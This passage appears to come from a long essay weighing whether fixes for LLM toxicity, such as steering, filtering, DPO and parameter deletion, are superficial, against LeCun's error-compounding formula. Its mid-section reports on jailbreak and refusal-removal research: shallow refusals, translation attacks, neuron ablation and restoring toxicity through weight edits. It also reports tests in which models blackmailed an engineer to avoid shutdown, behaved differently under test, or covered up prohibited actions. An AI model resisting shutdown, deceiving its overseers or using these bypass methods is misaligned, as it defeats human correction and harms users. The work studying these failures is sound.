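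P(next token) ∝ P(next token according to the LLM) × P(non-toxic | text with that token)^ω

The exponent ω sets the strength of the steering. For example, suppose the LLM continues "your brother is full of" with "crap" 10 percent of the time, and the smaller model estimates that the text has a 10 percent chance of being non-toxic with "crap" and a 90 percent chance with any other word. Setting ω = 1 lowers the probability of "crap" to 1.2 percent, and ω = 2 lowers it to about 0.14 percent. The LLM itself still assigns "crap" a probability of 10 percent, and the steering corrects it each time.

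A developer can also have the model write several drafts and deliver the one that a classifier scores as least toxic. If each draft has an independent chance p of being toxic, all n drafts are toxic with probability pⁿ. This is negligible for most prompts, but if nine drafts in ten are toxic, ten drafts will all be toxic 35 percent of the time. In the podcast episode *EP20* (The Information Bottleneck, 2025), LeCun objected that generating many drafts and filtering them takes a great deal of computation. Ten drafts do take ten times as much computation as one, but the model needs a new draft only when the filter blocks the last one. With the filter in the example, this averages about 1.03 drafts per reply, or somewhat more if some prompts repeatedly produce toxic drafts. LeCun's objection is much stronger for tasks such as long plans, where perhaps one draft in a thousand is good.

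### Fine-tuning and preference training

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. People write or select good answers, and the training software lowers the same penalty as in pretraining, −log p, on those answers. Gehman and colleagues tried a simple version on GPT-2 by training it further on non-toxic documents. The method's weakness is that the training data includes no examples of what the model should avoid.

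Preference training adds comparisons between better and worse answers. In the older procedure, a fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model to give each answer a score r, so that σ(r₁ − r₂) estimates the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the LLM to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

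Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the LLM on the pairs themselves, by minimizing

L = −E [ log σ ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer that people preferred and y_l the one they rejected. π_θ is the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from before training. Each fraction compares the probabilities that the two models give to the whole answer, so its logarithm is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if less. The number β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy; with a larger β, a smaller change gives the same loss. E is the average over all pairs.

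Suppose a user complains about a forgetful brother, and people prefer a civil reply to an insulting one. Before training, both fractions are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss for this pair is −log σ(0) = 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the civil reply and cuts the probability of the insulting one to a hundredth of what it was, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.46. Training adjusts the model most for pairs it still ranks in the wrong order.

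The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. Leaving the civil reply alone and cutting the insulting one to a two-hundredth would score exactly the same, and no term requires the model to forget how to insult people. Rafailov and colleagues also derive the ideal result of such training:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal preference training thus reweights the answers that the starting model could already give. With β = 0.1, an answer whose reward is lower by 1 becomes about 22,000 times less probable relative to the better answer, which is a great deal but not the same as removing it. Rafailov and colleagues want this. They give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should know about without repeating it in half its answers.

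### Costs to speakers of minority dialects

Every fix that relies on human labels can pick up the labellers' prejudices. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2: fine-tuning on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi and choosing the least toxic of ten drafts. All four reduced toxicity. The researchers then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty −log p, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. PPLM roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in mainstream English but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on equivalent mainstream tweets, and GeDi's strongest setting raised that ratio to almost 400. Crowdworkers who compared continuations of 100 tweets also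 found that the detoxified models tended to change the subject when a tweet was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues blame the training labels. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many of the comments labeled toxic are attacks on minorities that mention them by name. A classifier trained on these labels steers the model away from the dialect and from mentioning minorities, as well as from abuse. GPT-2 was a weak model, and few developers steer models this way now, but developers still use human labels.

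Newer work finds smaller drawbacks and some conflicting results. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on preference data in mainstream English and in a machine translation into African American English. All 17 predicted people's preferences less accurately in the translation, by an average of 4 percentage points. When the prompt requested a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English but the reply that gave the PIN higher in the translation. All 17 also scored the machine-translated answers lower. But on tweets and speech by real speakers, nine scored the African American English version higher and six the mainstream version, so part of the apparent bias may be a response to awkward translation.

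*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two recent open models on sentence openings from Wikipedia. The models refused more often when users introduced themselves as Black. When the request was in African American English instead, the models almost never refused, but their answers had a more negative tone, especially on politics and religion. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", which seems too strong for prompts that asked for nothing harmful. They also represented the dialect with a single sentence beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the models may have been reacting to slang in general.

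Safeguards may even reduce some differences in how models treat speakers of different dialects. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had its safety training removed. The altered version gave speakers of African American English even simpler explanations, which widened an existing gap.

The harm to speakers of other languages is clearer. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open classifiers, including two current guard models, on hateful sentences and harmless look-alikes in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of classifier and language, the classifier was worse at telling them apart than an individual native speaker. More capable classifiers did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Adjusting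 a classifier's threshold cannot solve this, because a threshold that misses less abuse also blocks more harmless speech.

### Three tests for a surface fix

People who call a fix superficial may mean any of three separate things: that it acts outside the model, that it leaves the toxic material in the model, or that it works only in situations like those the developer prepared for.

An output filter is a surface fix because it acts outside the LLM and leaves the model unchanged. It can still work across a wide range of prompts because it checks the finished reply. It can catch an insult however strange the prompt that led to it, as long as its classifier recognizes the insult.

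Preference training adjusts the same parameters that pretraining set, so in that sense it is not a surface fix. Its effect still looks superficial on paper, because the DPO loss makes bad answers improbable without requiring the model to lose the ability to write them. Experiments are needed to find out what actually happens inside the network.

The evidence is mixed on how well preference training carries over to new situations. Al Hasan and Biswas found that several generations of Llama models complied with fewer than 0.12 percent of the hateful prompts in one large test covering many groups and phrasings. But Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful English requests into languages with little training data raised the success rate of attacks on a widely used model from under 1 percent to 79 percent. Hofmann and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 described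 African Americans more favorably, but not speakers of their dialect, also suggests that the training carries over only partly. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO, a preference training method, does so.

The redesign argument defines a surface fix as one that leaves a harmful ability in the model, but its third premise depends on whether users can bring that ability out. A critic therefore has to show that ordinary users, or at least determined ones, can get a trained model to write insults often enough to matter.

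## Whether alignment training removes toxicity or only suppresses it

Researchers can read a network's internal activity, change or delete some of its parameters, and watch how the output changes. Since 2024 several teams have used these techniques to study how alignment training affects harmful language inside a model. If premise 2 of the redesign argument is right, what the model learned in pretraining should still be there after alignment training.

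### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer version of OpenAI's 2019 model. For each token, this network keeps a list of 1,024 numbers called the residual stream. Every layer adds to the list, and the final list determines the probability of each possible next token.

Much of what a layer adds comes from a component called the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which in this model holds 4,096 pairs of vectors. In each pair, the key vector k controls when the pair becomes active, and the value vector v is what the pair adds to the residual stream x:

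MLP(x) = g(x·k₁) v₁ + g(x·k₂) v₂ + … + g(x·k₄₀₉₆) v₄₀₉₆

The function g is large when the residual stream points in the same direction as the key, and close to zero when it points away. Each value vector makes some words more probable and others less probable.

To find the value vectors behind toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a probe to detect toxicity from the residual stream in the last layer. They used a Jigsaw dataset of 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the probe correctly classified 94 percent of the held-out comments. The probe is a single direction in the 1,024-dimensional residual stream. The researchers then searched the model for value vectors pointing in nearly that direction and kept 128 of them. One mainly promoted swearwords, another promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third promoted "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

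A vector might promote toxic words but have little effect on what the model writes. To test this, Lee and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 1,199 especially provocative openings from RealToxicityPrompts while subtracting a single vector from the residual stream. Subtracting the swearword vector lowered Perspective's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. The model became only slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

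Next they trained the model with DPO, a form of preference training that learns directly from pairs of answers. They built each of the 24,576 pairs from a Wikipedia sentence, using GPT-2's ordinary continuation as the preferred answer and a toxic continuation, produced by steering the model with PPLM, as the rejected one. The model stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. Its toxicity score was 0.208, lower than after any of the subtractions. Before training, GPT-2's most probable next word after "So I'm starting to think she's full of" was an obscenity. After training, the most probable word was "it", but the obscenity still ranked third and "crap" fifth.

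Training barely changed the parameters. Every part of the trained model scored above 0.99 against its original, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The toxic value vectors were practically unchanged, but they became active much less often. Tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a steady shift in the residual stream, which Lee and colleagues call an offset, and this shift kept the stream away from the keys that trigger the toxic vectors.

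Most of the offset came from pairs that were inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive pair has a coefficient slightly below zero, so a small change to its value vector pushes the residual stream very slightly in the opposite direction. Thousands of these pushes together are enough to keep the model from activating its toxic vectors, even though each parameter barely changes from its pretrained value. Lee and colleagues suspect this happens because preference training penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point.

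They also undid the training's effect on toxicity by multiplying just seven toxic key vectors by ten, so that even a weak match with the residual stream triggered a strong response. If training had lowered a match from 3 to 0.3, for example, multiplying by ten would bring it back to 3. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about what it had been before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text no worse than before the edit.

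This evidence for premise 2 is about as direct as it could be, but it covers only this model. GPT-2 medium has about 350 million parameters, a five-hundredth of GPT-3's number, and was five years old at the time. It had gone through no other post-training. The reversal also required editing the parameters, which someone chatting with Claude or Gemini cannot do. Lee and colleagues also offer their result as an explanation of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its alignment training was meant to prevent. That is plausible, but multiplying key vectors does not test what a cleverly worded prompt can do.

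### Why refusals can be shallow

Alignment training can also be superficial. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of a reply, which they called shallow safety alignment. A reply that opens with an apology goes on to refuse, but if something makes it open differently, the model may comply with a request it would otherwise have refused. Qi and colleagues concluded that alignment should extend beyond the first few tokens.

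Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, try to explain why alignment training does not remove toxicity. They start from the tendency of next-token prediction to continue whatever a text has begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. Pretraining data contains many refusals, so once a reply begins "I'm sorry, but", a pretrained model can finish the sentence without any safety training. Training on complete refusals therefore teaches the model little about the later words.

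The arithmetic of training shows how this works. When the training software lowers the penalty −log p for a token, the push on the model's raw score for that token is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose a pretrained model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 as the first word of a reply to a harmful request, and then gives each later word of the refusal a probability of 0.98. The push is 0.98 for the first word and 0.02 for each later one, so the first word gets 49 times as strong a push. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version. If the model gives every token after some point a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of its predictions there, which measures how much a small change in the parameters would alter them, is at most

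C × √(2ε)

where C is a constant that depends on the network. They show that both supervised fine-tuning and DPO therefore learn little from late tokens.

Real models meet this condition only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. The probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions and then levelled off, apparently at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the square root equals 1 and the theorem sets no limit. The researchers argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do equally well, and they treat the measurement as support for a weaker version of their claim. Autoregressive consistency is therefore probably part of the explanation, but the proof does not establish how large a part.

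The account gives LeCun some support, because it traces one weakness of alignment training to the way LLMs generate text. But it also suggests a remedy that doesn't require changing how they do so. If a model tends to continue a harmful passage wherever in the reply it begins, developers can train the model to stop and go back to refusing. Lyu and colleagues tried a simple version of this training. It made models more resistant to harmful passages in the middle of a reply, and they held up reasonably well against several other attacks.

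All of this research concerns refusals, so it provides little evidence about unprompted insults from a model in a friendly conversation, where there is no harmful request to refuse.

Refusals can also be fragile because they depend on a small part of the network. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, cite several earlier studies in which removing a few thousand neurons, or a single direction in the model's internal activity, largely stopped refusals and left other abilities intact. To test whether a model could learn to refuse without those neurons, they switched the neurons off gradually, starting with the most important. They continued preference training during this process so that the model had to rebuild its refusals elsewhere in the network.

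In tests on four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, this cut the success rate of some attacks by up to 90 percent. Attackers who removed three times as many neurons as they had needed before still had little success. Prompt-only attacks also became less effective, although the training did not target them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko left out attackers who retrain the model, which is a large omission for models anyone can download. Still, their result suggests that the fragility comes at least partly from how developers have trained LLMs so far, and that better training can reduce it.

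### Cutting harmful answers out of the parameters

When a model refuses to give a harmful answer, we learn little about its ability to write one. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters behind that ability in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models (14B and 32B).

They began by collecting harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model. For every parameter W they then computed a score,

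I = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is −log of the probability that the model gives to a harmful answer, and ∂L/∂W measures how L responds to a small change in W. Setting W to zero changes L by about −I. If I is −0.05, for example, deleting the parameter raises L by about 0.05 and makes the harmful answer about 5 percent less probable. Orgad and colleagues averaged the scores over many answers and picked the parameters that helped most. They spared any that also mattered for ordinary, harmless instructions, and set the rest to zero.

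The deleted parameters made up only about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an eight-billion-parameter model. The researchers then gave the models new harmful requests in five categories (hate speech, malware, physical harm, adult content and violations of privacy) and used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to answers that both complied with the request and would be useful to someone with bad intentions. The scores dropped sharply in all three models. When the researchers also disabled refusals, the models often wrote incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

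The models mostly kept their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. They lost most on following instructions, partly because they now refused too many requests, including some harmless questions about money. Deleting random parameters of similar size, or the next ones in the ranking, did not have the same effect. Orgad and colleagues could not remove factual knowledge in the same way without damaging other abilities, so the method does not work cleanly on every target.

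The different kinds of harmful output share parameters. When the researchers deleted the parameters they had identified from malware answers alone, the models also became much worse at writing hate speech and instructions for physical harm. These parameters hardly overlapped with those the models used for trivia questions. Hate speech and malware have little in common as texts, but developers train models to refuse both, which suggests that alignment training groups them together.

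Orgad and colleagues found other signs of this. In models that had only gone through pretraining, they could not reduce harmful answers nearly as much without losing other abilities. They also tested OLMo-3-7B after each stage of its training. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the deletion worked mostly by making the model refuse more, and the effect collapsed once they disabled refusals. From the DPO stage onwards, the deletion damaged the model's ability to produce harmful answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but not explicitly for safety, showed no such separation when they disabled its refusals. They acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could fully separate the effect of alignment training from that of more training in general.

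These findings support both sides of the dispute. Alignment training evidently reorganizes how a model produces harmful text, so it changes the parameters more than the term "surface fix" suggests. But the reorganized models were still open to jailbreaks until the researchers deleted part of them, so the reorganization alone did not make them behave more safely. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples after the deletion brought back most of the harmful answers, though some of these only looked like harmful answers and had no usable content.

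The contrast with GPT-2, where the toxic vectors hardly moved, may be smaller than it looks. Lee and colleagues measured how far individual parameters moved, while Orgad and colleagues measured how cleanly they could separate one ability from the others. Many small parameter changes could together affect how separable an ability is, even if no single parameter moves far. The newer models had also gone through far more post-training than GPT-2, which was trained on a few thousand pairs of Wikipedia continuations.

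After the deletion, the models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. This weakens the objection that a model must be able to write insults to moderate a forum. Orgad and colleagues think a system could in principle understand harm without being able to produce it. Such a system would probably be less useful to a novelist who needs a villain's threats, and perhaps to a history teacher who wants an accurate quotation.

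Deleting parameters is also something developers would do to a finished model. If it worked at full scale, it would be a later fix that removes most of an ability, and premise 2 could not be true of later fixes in general. Orgad and colleagues do not claim that it works at that scale, and they present the method as a way to study models, not yet as a defense.

### How far the training carries over

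Premise 2 also implies that if alignment training leaves the old habits in place, they should return in situations the training did not cover.

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples in one narrow field can make it behave badly on unrelated, harmless requests, an effect that Betley and colleagues described in 2025 as emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues studied it with training data on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. When they deleted a small set of parameters before the fine-tuning, the model still learned the bad advice, but its misbehavior spread much less. Deleting parameters they had found with one kind of advice usually limited the spread from another kind too. Deleting the parameters behind ordinary harmful answers did not, so emergent misalignment and ordinary harmful answers seem to have different causes inside the model.

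This is a problem for anyone who adapts an assistant to a special purpose, because careless training data in one field could undo good behavior in others. It also shows that training on a narrow topic can change a model's behavior broadly, and developers would like good training to have the same broad effect.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how different kinds of training affect misaligned conduct. This is not the same as toxicity, but the researchers could measure the effects of training on it precisely. Earlier tests had put AI models in fictional dilemmas, and some models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three such tests.

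| Examples used in training | Tokens | Misaligned conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of good conduct in nearly identical situations made surprisingly little difference. Adding reasons to the examples helped far more. In the most efficient training set, the AI advised someone facing a dilemma rather than facing one itself. The quality of that advice was crucial. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misaligned conduct was 19 percent.

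Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment in separate audits. The advice set also gave the best results in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training.

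Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a good deal of science fiction about dangerous AI. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats, whereas in the tests the models acted on their own with software tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if its good conduct were tied to the Claude character. This comes close to what premise 2 predicts, but more and better training of the same kind of model closed the gap.

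It is less clear how dependable such training is. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. They found that such improvements survived later reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that in a similar approach, the effects of training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI tended to disappear once the model learned to reason, and did not carry over to realistic chats and agent tasks. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement.

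In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update appeared in December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, so their methods had evidently not solved the problem. Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions.

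Toxicity may be an easier case than harmful actions by an agent, which can take almost any form. A slur is much the same in a chat about football as in one about tax, so a model that has learned to avoid it in one has less to learn in the other. This would fit the very low rates at which several generations of Llama models complied with hateful prompts in English, but those rates don't guarantee similar results in other languages or for insults that contain no rude words.

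### From capability to disposition

The ability to produce toxic language does not by itself make an LLM unsafe. Most adults know slurs and could shout one at the next person they meet, yet hardly anyone considers them dangerous for that reason. We judge people by what they tend to do and in what circumstances.

A disposition in this sense need not involve beliefs or values. For an LLM, it can simply be the probability of a toxic reply in each situation s that the model may encounter. The overall rate of toxic replies is then

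rate = Σ P(s) × P(toxic reply | s)

where P(s) is how often the situation arises and the sum runs over all situations. A model has the capability if P(toxic reply | s) is high in at least one situation, even if that situation never arises. To be unsafe in use, it needs a high rate, or a few situations in which a single toxic reply does great harm.

The formula also shows why a remaining capability matters. Suppose that 999,000 out of a million conversations are ordinary, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a toxic reply, and the other 1,000 are so unusual that the chance is one in ten. The model will produce about one toxic reply in the ordinary conversations and about 100 in the unusual ones. Further training on ordinary conversations could prevent at most one of these 101 replies. Nearly all the rest come from situations the developer may not have thought of, where a model that has lost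 the ability to produce toxic text is safer than one that has only learned not to use it.

Developers have to estimate this rate from proxies. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, these include fixed tests and observation of real use. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which can change how they act. In one OpenAI study, models that scored better on a test still tended to behave better in real use. Tests are therefore useful for ranking models, but a ranking does not establish how rare the failures are.

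In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025) gives a reason to doubt the comparison with people. He accepts that alignment training makes LLMs much less likely to misbehave in regular use, but argues that it gives them only shallow dispositions, which users can easily set against each other, whereas people can also think about what they ought to do.

Developers want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims sometimes conflict. The novelist's request for a villain's threats is a mild example, since writing them would be helpful but might seem harmful. A person would consider whether the threats are really for a novel and whether they name anyone real. Millière draws on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who distinguished duties that hold other things being equal from what one ought to do all things considered. For example, people have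 a duty to keep a promise, but preventing a serious accident can outweigh it. Psychologists similarly distinguish quick intuitive reactions from slower deliberation, through which a person can notice a conflict and overrule the first reaction.

According to Millière, LLMs lack a robust capacity of this kind, and a model follows whichever trained disposition the wording of the prompt activates most strongly. Someone who wants hate speech can then try to word the request so that it activates helpfulness most strongly. Millière argues that this is not simply gullibility about absurd stories, because LLMs usually recognize such a story as absurd when asked about it directly, and some successful manipulations contain nothing absurd. On this view, the model has the relevant knowledge but fails to apply it, which fits Orgad and colleagues' later finding that recognizing harmful content and producing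 it depend on largely separate parameters.

Millière may draw the contrast too sharply. He grants that people also fall for manipulation and that their deliberation sometimes fails to engage. In 2025 he judged that models trained to reason before answering had not solved the problem, but these models have improved a great deal since then. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples with ethical reasons reduced misconduct far more than examples of good conduct alone. Those reasons were part of the answers that users see, and they may not reflect how the model reached its decision. That hardly matters for the rate of toxic replies as long as the good behavior extends to new situations, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that it often does not.

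A restrained person will become suspicious or walk away if strangers keep pressing them to say something vile, but an attacker can usually start a fresh conversation with an LLM as often as they like. Wording that works on one copy of the model will probably also work on the others. Attackers can more easily use a capability that remains in a downloadable model, because they can also fine-tune it. The deletion experiments suggest that fine-tuning can restore even an ability that someone has tried to remove.

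How much a remaining capability matters depends on the harm. Coaxing a slur out of a chatbot does little harm when the user wanted it and could have typed it themselves. It becomes serious if they use the model to harass other people on a large scale, which Millière counts among the risks. Instructions for a weapon are more dangerous because the attacker may have no other way to get them, and a single success could be disastrous. In his slides, LeCun makes the argument from a remaining capability about toxic language, but it is much stronger for dangerous knowledge.

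## Arguments that no added safeguard can be enough

Experiments can show that current safeguards fail, but they can't rule out better ones. Several writers therefore argue from general principles that no safeguard added to an LLM could be enough. A sound argument of this kind would strongly support premise 3, that toxic language left in a model will surface too often in open-ended use. But some of these arguments apply equally to a system built differently, or to a person, so they give no reason for a redesign.

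### LeCun's formula

The best-known argument is a formula that LeCun has shown in talks since 2023. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance that any given token makes the answer wrong, is 0.001, then an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has about one chance in 22,000. Better training can lower e, but for any fixed e the probability of a correct answer still falls towards zero as answers get longer.

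The algebra is right, so the dispute is about the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is the same for every token, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error. LeCun is aware of at least the second. PPC Land quotes the words "assuming independence of errors" from his September 2025 slide. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that this was a strong assumption.

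Even with all three assumptions, the formula allows toxic replies to be very rare. Let e now be the probability that a token begins a toxic passage. As long as n × e is small, the chance of a toxic reply is very close to n × e, so doubling a reply's length roughly doubles that chance. If e is one in a billion, a 1,000-token reply is toxic about one time in a million. A user would have to read about 700 million tokens to have an even chance of meeting a toxic passage. That would take almost twelve years of eight-hour days at the reading speed LeCun assumes when he compares LLMs with people. Premise 3 depends on whether e is closer to one in a thousand or one in a billion, which the formula does not determine.

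The formula is also not specific to LLMs. A person with a tiny chance of saying something cruel in each conversation will almost certainly do so if they live long enough.

### Errors that a model can correct

Miranda suggests dropping the assumption that errors are permanent. In this alternative, the model is either on track or off it. At each token it leaves the track with probability e, and once off, it returns with probability r. After n tokens, the probability that it is on track is

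r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − r − e)ⁿ

The second term soon vanishes, so the probability settles at r/(r + e) instead of falling to zero. The table uses e = 0.001 and r = 0.1.

| Length in tokens | Never off track (LeCun's formula) | On track at the end, with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99% |

Such a model goes wrong about once in 1,000 tokens and recovers after about ten tokens. A mathematician who makes a mistake and corrects it may still produce a correct proof, even though the notes are messy.

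LLMs do correct themselves. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites an observation that the writer Gwern made in an online discussion in 2023. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can put down a wrong estimate and then correct it. The extra tokens then raise the chance of a correct final answer, whereas by LeCun's formula they could only lower it. This refutes the claim that errors can only accumulate, but it does not show how often models recover. The value r = 0.1 is only an example. Miranda proposes to estimate how often they recover by fitting both mathematical models to success rates at different lengths, but has not yet reported results.

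Arbuzov and colleagues also reject the constant error rate. Grammar and context nearly determine most tokens, while a few, such as a factual claim or a "therefore", decide whether the answer is right. With k of these key tokens in an answer of n tokens,

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate for key tokens and e_non the much lower rate for the others. One study they cite found that about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, that each is wrong 1 percent of the time, and that the others are never wrong. The answer is then correct 40 percent of the time, hardly better than LeCun's 37.

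How fast the chance of a correct answer falls with length depends on how k grows. If an answer ten times as long has ten times as many key tokens, the chance falls to 0.01 percent, and the decline is still exponential. If k grows with the square root of the length, the chance is about 6 percent, and if k stops growing, it stays at 40 percent. Arbuzov and colleagues think that k grows more slowly than n, because even a book depends on a limited number of decisions. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

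The assumption of independent errors can be wrong in either direction. If errors cluster, more answers will be free of errors at the same average error rate. But one error can also lead to another. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so they only had to carry out the steps. The models made more mistakes when their input already contained their own mistakes, and larger models were no less prone to this. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks drops sharply, typically once the output reaches between 10 and 300 items, and that it falls faster than independent errors would explain.

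*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) traces such failures to small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. These inaccuracies add up until they cross a threshold and the model predicts a wrong token. The paper's mathematical model of these errors, which has two adjustable numbers, matched the measured accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions.

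LeCun could fairly cite these findings, which suggest that his formula is too optimistic for some long mechanical tasks, but they do not show that the problem is permanent. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning before answering made errors less likely to lead to more errors. They also point out that small gains in accuracy per step have large effects. By LeCun's formula, raising that accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent increases the length of task a model can finish half the time from about 70 steps to about 700.

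### Long outputs with a checker

Much longer outputs can be correct when a system checks each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a wrong move. The system chose each move by a vote among several LLM calls.

A simple calculation shows how voting makes this possible. Suppose each call is wrong one time in a thousand, all wrong calls vote for the same wrong move, and the first move to get three votes wins. The wrong move then wins about once in 100 million votes, so a million moves in a row are all correct 99 percent of the time. Without voting, the probability of a million correct moves would be effectively zero (about 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵). This calculation assumes that the calls err independently. Voting cannot correct a mistake that all the calls share, such as one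 caused by a gap in the model's knowledge. A model that does not recognize a polite insult, for example, may well miss it in every draft.

A mathematical proof is a harder test, because one false step can invalidate it. In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an irreparable error, a proof of this length would be correct about once in 24 million attempts.

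However, Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude did not write the proof in one unguided run. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments along the way, but only arguments that pass the check are kept. The proof is therefore evidence of what an LLM can do with a checker and a mathematician, not of how long Claude can write unaided without a mistake. Still, the claim on LeCun's slide that the problem has no solution short of a major redesign is false, at least for mathematics, because a checker can be added to a finished model.

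LeCun responded to the news by asking on X why such an AI still cannot learn to drive the way a 17-year-old does, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). His response concerns the range of things AI can do and does not defend the formula.

No program can check a conversation for toxicity as Lean checks a proof. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, tries to say in general what difference this makes. He proves that a perfect checker that steps in from time to time reduces the errors that build up during generation. But he also derives a ceiling on reliability for every task,

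R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

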